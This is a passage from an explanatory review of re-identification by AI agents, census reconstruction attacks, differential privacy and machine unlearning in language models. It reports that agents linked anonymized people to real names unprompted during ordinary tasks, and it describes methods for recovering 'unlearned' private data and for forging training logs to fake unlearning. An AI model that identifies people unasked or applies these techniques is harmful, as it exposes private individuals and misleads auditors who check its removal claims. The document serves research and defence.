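Lermen and colleagues warn that these profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. People who link to their LinkedIn pages are not trying to hide, and they probably reveal more in their comments. The researchers expect the attack to identify fewer people in practice, but argue that its answers would remain reliable because it should not make more wrong guesses about ordinary users. However, its answers could still become less reliable if it made fewer correct guesses. The agent was wrong about 7% of the users in the test. If it were wrong just as often about more careful users but right about only 10% of them, the share of its answers that were correct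 would fall from 90% to about 57%. An attacker could demand more certainty before accepting an answer, but would then identify fewer people.

They also tried the agent on people who were meant to be anonymous. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI. The researchers ran the agent on the 33 who had described their past research, and judged that it identified nine correctly and two wrongly. They had no list of names to check these judgments against.

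In a separate experiment, Lermen and colleagues compared language models with the older approach by looking for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. For the older approach, they adapted the Netflix attack to use facts such as employers, cities and programming languages. Their own method had a model summarize each person's posts, used a text-similarity search to find candidates, and had other models compare the candidates and report a confidence level. The table shows each method's recall, the share of the 987 people it found, at two levels of precision.

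| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similarity search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search followed by a model's reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The 0.1% reflects how little identifying information survives when someone reduces people's comments to a checklist. It is not evidence that the Netflix attack had stopped working on film ratings. The reasoning step helped most when mistakes had to be rare, raising recall from 4.4% to 45.1%. As in the first experiment, the users had linked the two accounts themselves, and every person was among the candidates.

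Real attackers often search a dataset for people who are not in it. Lermen and colleagues examined this by splitting each Reddit user's comments into an earlier and a later profile and trying to match the two. They estimate that their method would find about 9% of the matchable users at 90% precision even if only one profile in 10,000 had a match. To be that precise, it could produce a false match for only about one in a million of the profiles that had no match. The 9% is a guess about how the method would perform at that scale, because the researchers tested only 5,000 such profiles, far too few to measure such a low rate.

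Some anonymized text has been hard to match to people. Lermen and colleagues cite work by Nyffenegger and colleagues in which models often recognized people from Wikipedia articles, but even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymized court decisions.

### The old releases, attacked again

If a model does better than an older method on new data, the new data may contain more clues. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (March 2026), Ko, Jeong and colleagues avoided this problem by returning to the Netflix ratings. They drew groups of 1,000 subscribers and gave each method a few of a subscriber's ratings, with deliberate errors. Half of the ratings were off by one star, on average, and the dates could be wrong by up to three weeks.

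When the attacker knew only two ratings, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 picked the right subscriber 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the method from 2008. Part of that gap arose because the researchers first set the older method to accept dates only within two weeks. Allowing three weeks, to match the errors in the dates, raised its accuracy to 60.2%. Another model, Claude 4.5, was right 53.3% of the time, and its results varied widely between groups. With eight ratings, both models and the older method were right at least 97% of the time.

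The agents had no access to the web in this test, so GPT-5 did better with the same data and side information. Ko and colleagues inspected the runs, and what they found suggests that GPT-5 made more use of weak clues, such as how close the dates were, where Claude 4.5 often left several candidates unresolved. The improvement was large only when the attacker had little side information. For an attacker who knows more, the main benefit is convenience, because the researchers could give the agents general instructions in plain English instead of designing a scoring method and tuning it by hand.

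The researchers also returned to the AOL logs. They removed histories in which users had plainly identified themselves, then chose 40 in which the same places, jobs or unusual interests kept coming up. An agent using Google's Gemini read each history and searched the web for someone who fitted. It found ten people whose identities the researchers could support with public evidence. Because they had picked promising histories, this rate can't be used to estimate the share of all AOL users who are at risk. The result does show that an agent could find people in logs that AOL had withdrawn nearly 20 years earlier.

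AI agents can also identify people when nobody asks them to. Ko and colleagues built test cases that paired an anonymized source with one that contained names, and gave agents an ordinary task that involved both. Claude 4.5 linked the anonymous person to the right name in 16 of 20 such cases. Instructions to protect privacy could suppress this, but the agents then did worse at the task.

### Protection that depended on the cost of searching

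The Netflix ratings and AOL searches stayed the same after 2006, but the data around them changed. In *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, a look back at their Netflix paper, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) observe that the basic idea of combining facts was already about 60 years old. They say the newer development was how much companies and websites had come to collect about everyone.

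Once someone has connected a name to a Netflix record, the whole viewing history becomes side information that attackers can use. If that person later opens an account elsewhere under a new pseudonym and mentions a few of the same films, an attacker can connect that account to her as well. Ohm describes this as accretion, in which each match makes the next one easier.

Searching through all this information used to be expensive, and that expense provided much of the protection. Ko and colleagues write that anonymization had held up because re-identification was costly, not because it was impossible. Lermen and colleagues call this kind of protection "practical obscurity". They claim that their models do the work for far less money, not that the models find things a skilled investigator would miss.

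If an investigator needs three hours per account and charges $50 an hour, investigating 10,000 accounts would cost $1.5 million. Few people would spend that without a particular target in mind. At the prices in the Hacker News experiment, an agent could try to identify the people behind all 10,000 accounts for between $10,000 and $40,000. Someone could then search first and decide afterwards which people were interesting.

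The AOL and Netflix releases had only made the identifying information hard to extract, and nobody had established how easy an attack could become. Narayanan and Shmatikov recommend placing the burden of proof on data holders, rather than critics, so that data holders must show that others cannot link the data to people.

Websites can still make new attacks harder by limiting how quickly anyone can download posts or by blocking bulk exports. Lermen and colleagues suggest both, but they doubt that AI companies can detect the attacks, since each step looks like an ordinary request to summarize, search or rank text. None of these measures would protect the people in the AOL and Netflix files, since others already have copies.

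## Privacy guarantees that hold whatever the attacker knows

AOL and Netflix published a separate history for each person. An organization can instead publish only totals, such as the number of people of each age in a town, but an attacker with enough overlapping totals can work out the individual values.

Dwork, in *An American privacy emergency*, gives the example of a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each of which has one brewery and one bottling company. To hide how many people each company employs, a statistical agency publishes only combined figures for two companies at a time. Suppose it reports:

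- 17 employees at the two North Bend companies
- 29 at the two South Bend companies
- 32 at the two breweries
- 21 at the two publicly owned companies, which are the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler

The last two figures add up to 53, which counts the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend company once. Subtracting the 29 employees in South Bend leaves 24, so the North Bend brewery employs 12 people. The other three companies must then employ 5, 20 and 9.

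### Why small errors do not prevent reconstruction

The agency could add a small error to each total. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that this fails to protect privacy if the agency answers too many questions too accurately. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Aloni Cohen, Nikolov, Schutzman and colleagues, 2020) gives the short proof.

Imagine a hospital with 1,000 patients, and an attacker who knows everything about them except which ones have a certain infection. The attacker can ask how many patients in any group are infected, and each answer is off by less than 50. The attacker asks about every possible group, then chooses any list of infected patients that fits all the answers. There is always at least one such list, because the true list fits.

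The chosen list must be right about at least 800 patients. If it were wrong about more than 200, it would mark either more than 100 infected patients as healthy or more than 100 healthy patients as infected. In the first case, the group made up of exactly those infected patients has a true count of more than 100, so the hospital's answer for it was more than 50. The count from the list is zero, which is too far from that answer, so the attacker would already have rejected the list. The second case works the same way. In general, if the answers for *n* people are off by less than *αn*, the attacker gets at most 4*αn* people wrong.

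Nobody could ask about all 2<sup>1000</sup> groups, but Dinur and Nissim also found a practical attack, in which the number of random questions grows only in proportion to the number of people. It works only if the errors are well below the square root of the number of people, which is 1,000 for a database of a million. A commercial system called Diffix tried to prevent reconstruction with less noise than this theory calls for, and some of the researchers who wrote *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* reconstructed data from it.

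Larger errors defeat the practical attack without guaranteeing privacy. A hospital could calculate its totals from a random half of its patients and double the results. The errors would be large enough to stop anyone from reconstructing the whole database, but the totals could still reveal everything about the patients in that half.

### The reconstruction of the 2010 census

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from its 2010 census of 308.7 million people. Many of these statistics described a single census block, the smallest area the Bureau uses, which can have just one resident. To protect people's privacy, the Bureau had first swapped the locations of some households in its records. It considered the resulting file of individual records too sensitive to publish, but it published detailed tables made from it.

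In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023), Abowd, Adams and colleagues, many of them at the Bureau, tried to rebuild the file from 34 of the published tables. They treated each count as an equation about the unknown records and used software to find records that satisfied all the equations. For one Alabama block, they proved that only one set of 16 records fitted. It included one man aged 67 to 69, who was White and not Hispanic. Anyone who knew that a man of that age lived there could learn how he had answered the questions on race and ethnicity.

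Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected to earlier versions of this work, arguing that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fitted the tables. Abowd and colleagues answered by calculating how far any two reconstructions of a block could differ. With ages sorted into 38 groups, 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, had only one possible reconstruction. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of the records could differ. An outsider can check both figures from the published tables.

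Another objection was that the Census Bureau's attack did barely better than guessing. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, cites a simulation by Ruggles and Van Riper that assigned ages and sexes at random and assumed that race and ethnicity would be right 78% of the time. The simulation matched 41% of records, while the Bureau's attack matched 45%.

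Abowd and colleagues accept that the overall rates are similar, but argue that the results are different for people who differ from their neighbors. They tested an attacker who had accurate names, addresses, ages and sexes and wanted to learn race and ethnicity. The right-hand column covers people who lived in a block with only one possible reconstruction, were the only resident of their sex and age group in that block, and were not of its most common race or ethnicity.

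| Method | Right about everyone it matched | Right about the most exposed people it matched |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction from the tables | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| Guessing the block's most common answer | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Guessing in proportion to the block's answers | 66.3% | 20.2% |

Guessing works for most people because neighbors tend to be alike, so we can learn little about privacy from the left-hand column. The right-hand column is good evidence that the tables revealed individual answers. The attack matched 2.4 million of the 3.4 million exposed people and was right about 2.3 million of them. The 95% describes those matches, but the paper's summary applies it to all 3.4 million.

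A real attacker would have had worse data. With commercial files from around 2010, the attack was right about 560,000 of the 587,000 exposed people it matched. But this test left out anyone the files placed in the wrong block, and a real attacker could not have known who those people were. Only 37% of the commercial records agreed with the census on a person's block, sex and age group.

In *Response to Hullman's Blog Post*, Ruggles takes his critic's main point to be that reconstruction beats chance in blocks with fewer than ten residents. But the Bureau's later results extend to blocks with up to 99 residents, where the attack was right more than half the time about the 23.8 million people who differed from their block's majority.

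*It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census confidentiality, points out that no outsider is known to have revealed an identified person's answers from the decennial census. That is weak evidence of safety, since a successful attacker may have no reason to report the attack. But the Bureau's experiment revealed only race and ethnicity, which a neighbor might already know. Abowd and colleagues expect other tables would expose more sensitive facts, such as whether a child was adopted, but they did not test this.

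### Differential privacy

In 2006 Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith proposed a definition of privacy that limits how much any one person's record can affect a release. A procedure *M* is differentially private if

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

The symbols have these meanings:

- *M* is the procedure that turns data into a release, including any random choices it makes.
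- *D* is a dataset, and *D*′ is the same dataset with one person's record removed or changed.
- *S* is any set of possible releases, and Pr is the probability that the actual release is in that set.
- *ε* (epsilon) is a number that the publisher chooses, and *e* is about 2.718.

The inequality must hold for every such pair of datasets, in both directions, and for every *S*. Including someone's record can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely if *ε* is 0.1, and at most 2.7 times as likely if *ε* is 1. Certified unlearning adapts this comparison to AI models.

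Since the 1960s, survey researchers have used a simple method called randomized response that meets the definition. In one version, each person secretly flips a coin before answering a sensitive yes-or-no question. If it lands heads, they tell the truth. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so *ε* = ln 3, or about 1.1.

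Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that someone's true answer is yes, or odds of 1 to 9. Hearing "yes" triples the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. Hearing "no" cuts them to 1 to 27, or about 4%. An attacker who started at 50% because of side information would move to 75% after a "yes". Side information can change the starting odds, but the answer can never multiply them by more than 3, as long as the coin flips stay secret.

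The survey still produces useful totals. If everyone's true answer were no, about 25% of 10,000 people would still say "yes". Each percentage point of people whose true answer is yes adds half a point to that figure. So if 30% say "yes", the estimated share whose true answer is yes is 10%. The margin of error is about three times what it would be if everyone told the truth.

An agency that already has the true answers can add noise to the total instead. One person changes a count by at most 1, so the agency can add a random whole number whose probability falls by a factor of *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> with each step away from zero. If *ε* is 1, the published count is within 1 of the truth about 80% of the time. An error of that size is negligible for a town of 10,000 but large for a block with one resident.

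An exact count cannot meet the definition for any *ε*. If the true count is 12, the agency publishes 12 with probability 1. Without one of those 12 people, it would publish 12 with probability 0, and *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> times 0 is still 0. Rounding has the same problem, because adding or removing one person can change the rounded value.

### Later processing and repeated releases

Nothing an attacker does to a differentially private release can weaken the guarantee. Suppose a program turns the release into a guess about someone. The releases that lead to a particular guess form a set *S*, and the inequality already limits how much that person's record can change the probability of that set. The same argument covers programs and datasets that don't exist yet. Pixelated text lacked this protection, because processing the image in a new way could reveal more.

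Repeated releases do reveal more, but the publisher can calculate a limit on how much. If two releases use separate random choices, their ratios multiply, and

*e*<sup>*ε*₁</sup> × *e*<sup>*ε*₂</sup> = *e*<sup>*ε*₁ + *ε*₂</sup>,

so the values of *ε* add up. If someone answers the survey question five times with new coin flips and says "yes" each time, the attacker's odds grow by a factor of 3<sup>5</sup> = 243. The 10% becomes 96%.

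Without such a rule, a publisher would have to reconsider all its earlier releases before each new one. In *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, Jarmin and colleagues (2023) point out that two releases can each seem low-risk but be disastrous together. They write that the Bureau had assessed its 2010 products separately, which was standard practice. They also reject the idea that differential privacy eventually forces an agency to stop publishing, since the agency can decide that another release is worth a higher total *ε*.

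### The 2020 census and the ban on noise

The Bureau used differential privacy for its 2020 census. To test the new system, Abowd and colleagues applied it to the 2010 data and repeated their attack. Among the most exposed people it matched, the attack was now right 21.8% of the time, close to the 20.2% that proportional guessing had achieved. If the Bureau had instead swapped the locations of half of all households, the attack would have been right 77.9% of the time. These results measure the system's resistance to one attack, while its formal guarantee depends on the *ε* the Bureau chose.

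In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the U.S. Census Bureau, banned noise in new statistical products. The Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) cites concerns that noise had made statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. The Bureau may now protect data only by making it coarser or, as a last resort, withholding it. Dwork, with co-signers including Abowd, wrote the brewery example to show that coarser totals can still reveal exact values.

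The order rules out differential privacy, since exact and rounded counts cannot satisfy the definition. The Bureau could still protect people by publishing much less, and it acknowledges that the methods it may still use can reduce the detail available for small areas and groups. It plans to release a trial product for the 2030 census in mid-2027. The order leaves the noise in the published 2020 tables in place. But if the Bureau published new exact tables from the same responses, the earlier guarantee would not cover what the two sets of tables revealed together.

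### Limits of the guarantee

Differential privacy does not stop anyone from learning general facts and applying them to a particular person. Jarmin and colleagues give the example of a large study linking smoking to cancer, which could lead an insurer to charge a smoker more even if he took no part in the study. Similarly, 96.7% of the residents of Lincoln County, West Virginia, identified as White alone in 2020, so a guess that a given resident is White will usually be right whether or not she filled in the census form.

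The definition protects one record at a time. If the records of four household members all reveal the same fact, the limit on what an attacker can learn about the household rises from *ε* to 4*ε*. A fact that appears in thousands of records gets almost no protection.

A large *ε* makes the guarantee nearly meaningless. If *ε* is 10, a release can multiply an attacker's odds by up to 22,026, enough to raise a 1 in 10,000 chance to 69%. The attacker may not learn that much in practice, but the guarantee allows it. A publisher that advertises differential privacy without giving its *ε* has therefore promised very little.

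The proof also assumes that the software does what the mathematics describes. If an attacker can predict the program's random numbers, they can subtract the noise. Computers also store fractions with limited precision, so a carelessly written program can produce some noisy values from one dataset that it could never produce if one record were changed. A single such value can reveal which dataset the program used. The guarantee covers only what the publisher releases, so it does not help if someone steals the original records.

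### Risk estimates that depend on what attackers know

Publishers who use other methods often estimate the risk of re-identification instead. Narayanan and colleagues show that such estimates can depend heavily on what the attacker is assumed to know. Their example is a set of insurance records released for the Heritage Health Prize, a contest to predict patients' future health. The team that anonymized the records put the probability of re-identifying a person at 0.84%, assuming among other things that an attacker would not know the order of a patient's claims. Narayanan made a different but also plausible assumption, that an attacker knew the year of each visit, and found that up to 12.5% of the patients in the same records were vulnerable.

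Differential privacy requires no assumption about what attackers know. The publisher states a limit on how much any one person's record can affect the release, and that limit holds even against an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset. Governor Weld, by contrast, assured the public that patients' privacy was safe without specifying what an attacker would be unable to learn, so his claim was too vague to prove.

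## Unlearning: whether knowledge is removed or suppressed

Unlearning can be checked against a standard, unlike Governor Weld's promise. The model should behave as if it had never seen the data. Researchers first wanted this for privacy, because European law lets people demand that companies delete their personal data, and a trained model may have memorized it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo et al., 2025) notes that people now also use the word for a different goal, keeping unwanted content out of a model's outputs.

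### Retraining and its cheaper substitutes

The most direct way to meet the standard is to delete the data and train a new model from scratch. Training involves chance, such as in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data usually give different weights. The strict version of the standard, exact unlearning, therefore requires a method to produce every possible model with the same probability as retraining would, as *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) defines it.

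Retraining a large model for every deletion request would cost far too much. A cheaper exact method splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers. With 20 equal parts, deleting one record means retraining one model on a twentieth of the data. But the developer has to plan for this before training, and Cooper and colleagues point out that nobody can apply it to an existing model such as Llama 3.

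Certified removal adjusts the existing weights and comes with a proof that the result is close to what retraining would give. The usual definition borrows the inequality from differential privacy. For every set *S* of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> × Pr[retrained model ∈ *S*],

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. The proofs depend on mathematical assumptions about how the model learns. According to Cooper and colleagues, nearly all of them cover simpler systems, such as classifiers, and do not carry over directly to models that generate text. Researchers are trying to extend them, and *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) cites several attempts from 2025 that deal with neural networks.

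For language models, developers mostly use fine-tuning instead, with no proof. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). If it gives the correct token a probability *p*, the loss for that token is −log *p*. Ordinary training lowers this loss, and a method called gradient ascent raises it on the text to forget. Doing only that can wreck the rest of the model, so a common variant adds a second term and maximizes

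(average of −log *p* on the text to forget) − *λ* × (average KL divergence on the text to keep).

The KL divergence measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's, and *λ* sets how heavily that movement counts.

Suppose the model is about to write a digit of someone's insurance number. If it has memorized the digit and gives it a probability of 99%, the loss is 0.01. A model that had never seen the number would give each of the ten digits a probability of about 10%, for a loss of 2.3. Unlearning that trains the model to raise the loss can continue past that point. It would favor a probability of 0.01%, where the loss is 9.2, even though a model that gives the right digit such a low probability still has information about it.

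### Postcodes at the bottom of the ranking

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested what such methods leave behind. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. They fine-tuned a model on 6,400 questions and answers about these people until it got every answer exactly right. Then they tried to make it forget one kind of detail about a few of them, using five methods:

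- Gradient ascent raises the loss on the text to forget and does nothing else.
- Gradient difference also trains the model in the ordinary way on text to keep.
- Gradient ascent with KL is the variant in the formula above.
- Preference optimization trains the model to give answers such as "I don't know".
- Negative preference optimization lowers the probability of the right answer, but pushes less and less once that probability is far below its original value.

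After gradient ascent with KL, the model answered questions about the forgotten postcodes with meaningless strings of digits, and Hu and colleagues' forgetting score was 100%. But the model still ranked the possible characters for each position in the postcode, and the right one was usually last. The researchers recovered nearly 97% of the characters by picking the lowest-ranked one for each position. They describe this as 97% of the postcodes, but it is a share of characters. The test covered only five people, with four questions about each, and about 116 of the 120 characters were right.

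Gradient ascent pushes the true digit to the bottom of the ranking, whether it is 7 or 4, so anyone who knows how the method works can recover the digit by checking which one is ranked last. Similarly, the sign of the tiny output in Rosati and colleagues' one-weight model still revealed the secret label. To remove the digit, a method would have to leave a ranking that does not depend on which digit was true.

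As a comparison, Hu and colleagues trained another model on the same data, minus the facts to be forgotten. For postcodes and insurance numbers, reading this model's ranking from the bottom gave results no better than its ordinary answers, so the 97% is unlikely to have come from the format of postcodes or from other people's data.

Preference optimization left the right answers near the top of the ranking. When the researchers restricted the model to valid blood types, its error rate fell from 85% to 10%. For years of birth, the error score fell from 82% to 3%, or an average error of about 0.6 years. Negative preference optimization resisted this recovery better, though its forgetting scores were lower to begin with. Some of the information still remained, because the model's highest-ranked postcodes included one closer to the truth than the best of an equal number of random guesses.

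Zhang and colleagues had earlier revived unlearned knowledge by storing a model's weights at lower precision, a common way to save memory. Unlearning tends to change the weights only slightly, and rounding can erase such small changes. Hu and colleagues tried this method on years of birth and insurance numbers, and it barely worked. It helped most with insurance numbers after negative preference optimization, where the error score fell from 87% to 78%.

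Lower precision could even make the answers harder to recover. After gradient ascent with KL, reading insurance numbers from the bottom of the ranking had an error score of 11% at normal precision and 80% after the researchers rounded the weights to four bits. Hu and colleagues write that combining rounding with reading from the bottom of the ranking gave the strongest recovery from the three gradient-ascent methods, but their figures show this only for gradient difference. A tester who tried only rounding would have concluded that the private details were gone.

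### Whether unrelated facts come back

Hu and colleagues could read the ranking in reverse because they knew how the methods worked. Relearning tests require less knowledge of where a method puts the answer. In the simplest kind, a tester retrains the model on the facts it was meant to forget and measures how quickly they return. Fast recovery suggests that the model still had the facts, but any model can learn facts from examples, and it is hard to set a speed that separates recovery from new learning.

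Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a way to test whether retraining recovers suppressed facts or teaches them again. They collected facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. A model cannot work out from the dates of other events whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If it answers such questions correctly after the retraining, the answers must already have been in its weights, and the retraining only undid a general tendency not to give them.

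Their main experiments used Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and retrained it on 628 facts before testing it on 157 others. They compared its accuracy with that of the original model after the same retraining:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model.

For facts the model learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods Deeb and Roger tried. The methods were gradient difference, training the model on wrong answers, and RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activity when it reads harmful text. Retraining brought back the forgotten years even after they strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on questions it was supposed to get right had dropped to 25%.

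They also checked that the test could distinguish removed knowledge from suppressed knowledge. They took a model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays and retrained it on some of them. Its accuracy on the rest was at most 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing among four answers. They then built a model that was certain to contain the birthdays by teaching them to the first half of its layers and applying unlearning only to the second half. Its accuracy was 35% before retraining and 83% afterwards.

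Deeb and Roger got different results for invented birthdays, which they taught the model by fine-tuning and then tried to remove in the ordinary way. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so its effects are easier to reverse. Tests on invented people may therefore overstate how well unlearning removes knowledge from the original training.

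But Hu and colleagues had also fine-tuned their model on invented facts, and could still read many of them after gradient ascent. The two experiments used different models and settings, so they do not contradict each other, but they suggest that facts can survive in a form that retraining on other facts does not reveal. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this limit, giving the example of a method that hides each fact in a different part of the model. Their test also cannot cover a skill such as writing code, which is hard to split into independent facts.

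### Newer methods under relearning tests

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on newer methods in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They used multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a proxy benchmark for dangerous knowledge. The table shows accuracy on its cybersecurity questions.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on other facts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6% | not tested |
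| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| MLP Breaking, which changes the output of certain layers | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking with filtered updates | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with filtered updates and Xiao and colleagues' method | 25.9% | 31.6% |

With the last combination, retraining recovered only 5.7 percentage points of accuracy, and the model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 65.1% to 64.7%. Most of the improvement came from the filtering, which earlier researchers had developed. Adding the new method to RMU without the filter lowered the model's accuracy after retraining by less than one percentage point.

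Xiao and colleagues also offer an explanation of why relearning is usually so easy. A model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, and a few patterns account for most of the differences between one text and another. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes those dominant patterns. Many texts share them, so retraining on other facts changes them back. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of a change that retraining reverses is about

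1 − *e*<sup>−*cσ*²*T*</sup>,

where *σ*² is how much the texts vary along a pattern, *T* is the number of retraining steps and *c* is a constant. By the time retraining has reversed 99% of the change along one pattern, it has reversed only about 4.5% along a pattern with a hundredth of the variation. Xiao and colleagues' method therefore concentrates on the minor patterns.

By the same formula, an attacker could also reverse those changes by training 100 times as long. The researchers argue that the attacker's training signal for minor patterns would mostly cancel out, however long the training ran. Until someone tests this argument with much longer attacks, their result supports the claim that relearning is harder more strongly than the claim that the knowledge is gone.

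The text that best restores forgotten knowledge may not be the text a developer expects. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget the names of some invented authors. Retraining it on other facts about the same authors did little to bring the names back, but retraining it on similarly worded questions about the names of different authors worked much better. Paraphrasing the forgotten questions in many ways before unlearning reduced this effect.

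In another experiment by Yoon and colleagues, meaningless placeholder text revived answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as text about him did. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports a different result for other unlearning methods, where a few related examples fully restored the forgotten knowledge but unrelated ones did not. If the Harry Potter result holds more widely, a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model for a harmless purpose could undo the unlearning by accident.

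Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, examined 398 publicly released models that had undergone unlearning by eight methods. They looked for signs of forgotten names in the models' internal activity when the names did not appear in the output. In 85% of the models they found more signs than in a model that had never trained on the facts, and in 73% the difference was statistically significant. The number of signs predicted how fast and how fully a model would recover under retraining, but not which facts would return. Negative preference optimization did best, with only 46% of its models showing more signs than the model that had never trained on the facts.

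Song and colleagues then trained models to do well on their own audit. The audit scores improved, but retraining recovered more of the supposedly forgotten knowledge than before. The training had suppressed the knowledge on that audit without removing it. A developer who uses an audit during training therefore needs a different one to show that the unlearning worked.

Other recent work reports similar results. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that the methods that looked best before retraining deteriorated the most after it. *BLADE* (2026) presents a method that outperforms the others in its comparison before retraining but also deteriorates after it. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted relearning better than gradient ascent did, but not as well as a retrained model.

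Some apparent recovery of forgotten material comes from repairing general damage to the model. In one of the TRIAGE experiments, gradient ascent had damaged a model so badly that its accuracy on general questions was 26%. Retraining raised that to 55%, and accuracy on the forgotten material rose as well. Much of that second rise came from the general repair, so testers need to check accuracy on unrelated questions before they call a gain recovery.

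### Training a fresh model on the unlearned model's outputs

A model can behave almost exactly as if it had never learned something and still relearn it quickly. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on English and Korean, and a second on English only as the target for unlearning. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs almost perfectly matched the English-only model's, including on Korean text. When they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster.

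They also trained a new model with random starting weights to match the same outputs, a method called distillation. This copy relearned Korean about as slowly as the ideal model. Its starting weights held no knowledge of Korean, and it did not gain that knowledge from the outputs it copied.

In practice a developer has no ideal model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore used ordinary unlearning to suppress a model's Korean, then trained a fresh model on that model's outputs. The copy was much harder to retrain in Korean than the original suppressed model, and in some cases nearly as hard as a model that had never seen Korean. The method worked less well when the initial unlearning was poor.

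Training a fresh model is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of replacing it. The weights at the start of the copying were

(1 − *α*) × unlearned weights + *αβ* × random noise,

where *β* sets the strength of the noise. If *α* is 0, the copy starts as the unlearned model, and as *α* approaches 1, almost nothing of that model is left. Higher values made the copy harder to retrain but took more computing power to repair. At the strongest setting, the copy resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing cost. Lee and colleagues had to label only 0.01% of the training data as wanted or unwanted, whereas filtering requires a decision about all of it.

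These results come from models with about 100 million weights, far fewer than commercial models have. On a model with 2 billion weights and the WMDP questions, the method slowed relearning but lowered a general knowledge score by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the copy too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. They may be right, but a developer would have to pay for a much larger run to find out. The extra cost would be smaller for a developer who already planned to distill the model, as companies often do to make models cheaper to run.

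### Why weights cannot prove that a model forgot

If a model's outputs cannot settle whether it has forgotten something, examining its weights cannot settle it in general either. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed this in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, because training on different datasets can produce the same model.

Each training step uses a small batch of examples and changes each weight by the average of the changes computed from those examples. If one example would raise a weight by 2 and another by 6, the step raises it by 4. Two other examples that would raise it by 3 and 5 have the same effect. A developer who wanted to avoid unlearning someone's record could search for batches without it that give nearly the same steps, and write those into the training log. The log would then look like that of a model never trained on the record,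 although the developer had not changed any weights. Thudi and colleagues call this forging and did it on standard models and datasets, with a small error at each step.

They conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, as privacy is in differential privacy. A developer can only show that it ran a suitable procedure and let outsiders check. This applies to certified removal too, since the proof covers the method and someone still has to confirm that the developer used it. Deeb and Roger's definition of removal supports the same conclusion. It requires that the weights would have been the same if the fact had been different, which cannot be determined from a single set of weights.

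Later researchers have questioned how practical forging is. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) cites findings that exact forging is unrealistic, because tiny rounding errors grow during training, and that auditors can often detect approximate forging. It also proves limits on how much suitable replacement data can exist. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs that a developer carried out the unlearning process, with defenses against known kinds of forging. Both make cheating harder, but auditors still need evidence about the process.

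An auditor can still *disprove* a claim of removal by examining a model's weights. If the auditor extracts someone's nine-digit insurance number from the model without ever having seen it, the match is unlikely to be a lucky guess, since a random guess has a one-in-a-billion chance of being right.

### Why removal would not control outputs

Even a developer who had retrained a model from scratch could not promise that it would never produce the removed content. Cooper and colleagues give the example of an image model whose training data contained no copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. The model could still draw him when asked, because the data included personal photographs that showed the character. A text model could also produce a phone number that was not in its training data, from general patterns in phone numbers.

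Users can also supply what is missing. A user might give a retrained model someone's age and address, and the model could infer a health condition from what it had learned about similar people. Differential privacy does not prevent such inferences either. A user could also paste the forgotten material into the prompt and ask the model to work with it.

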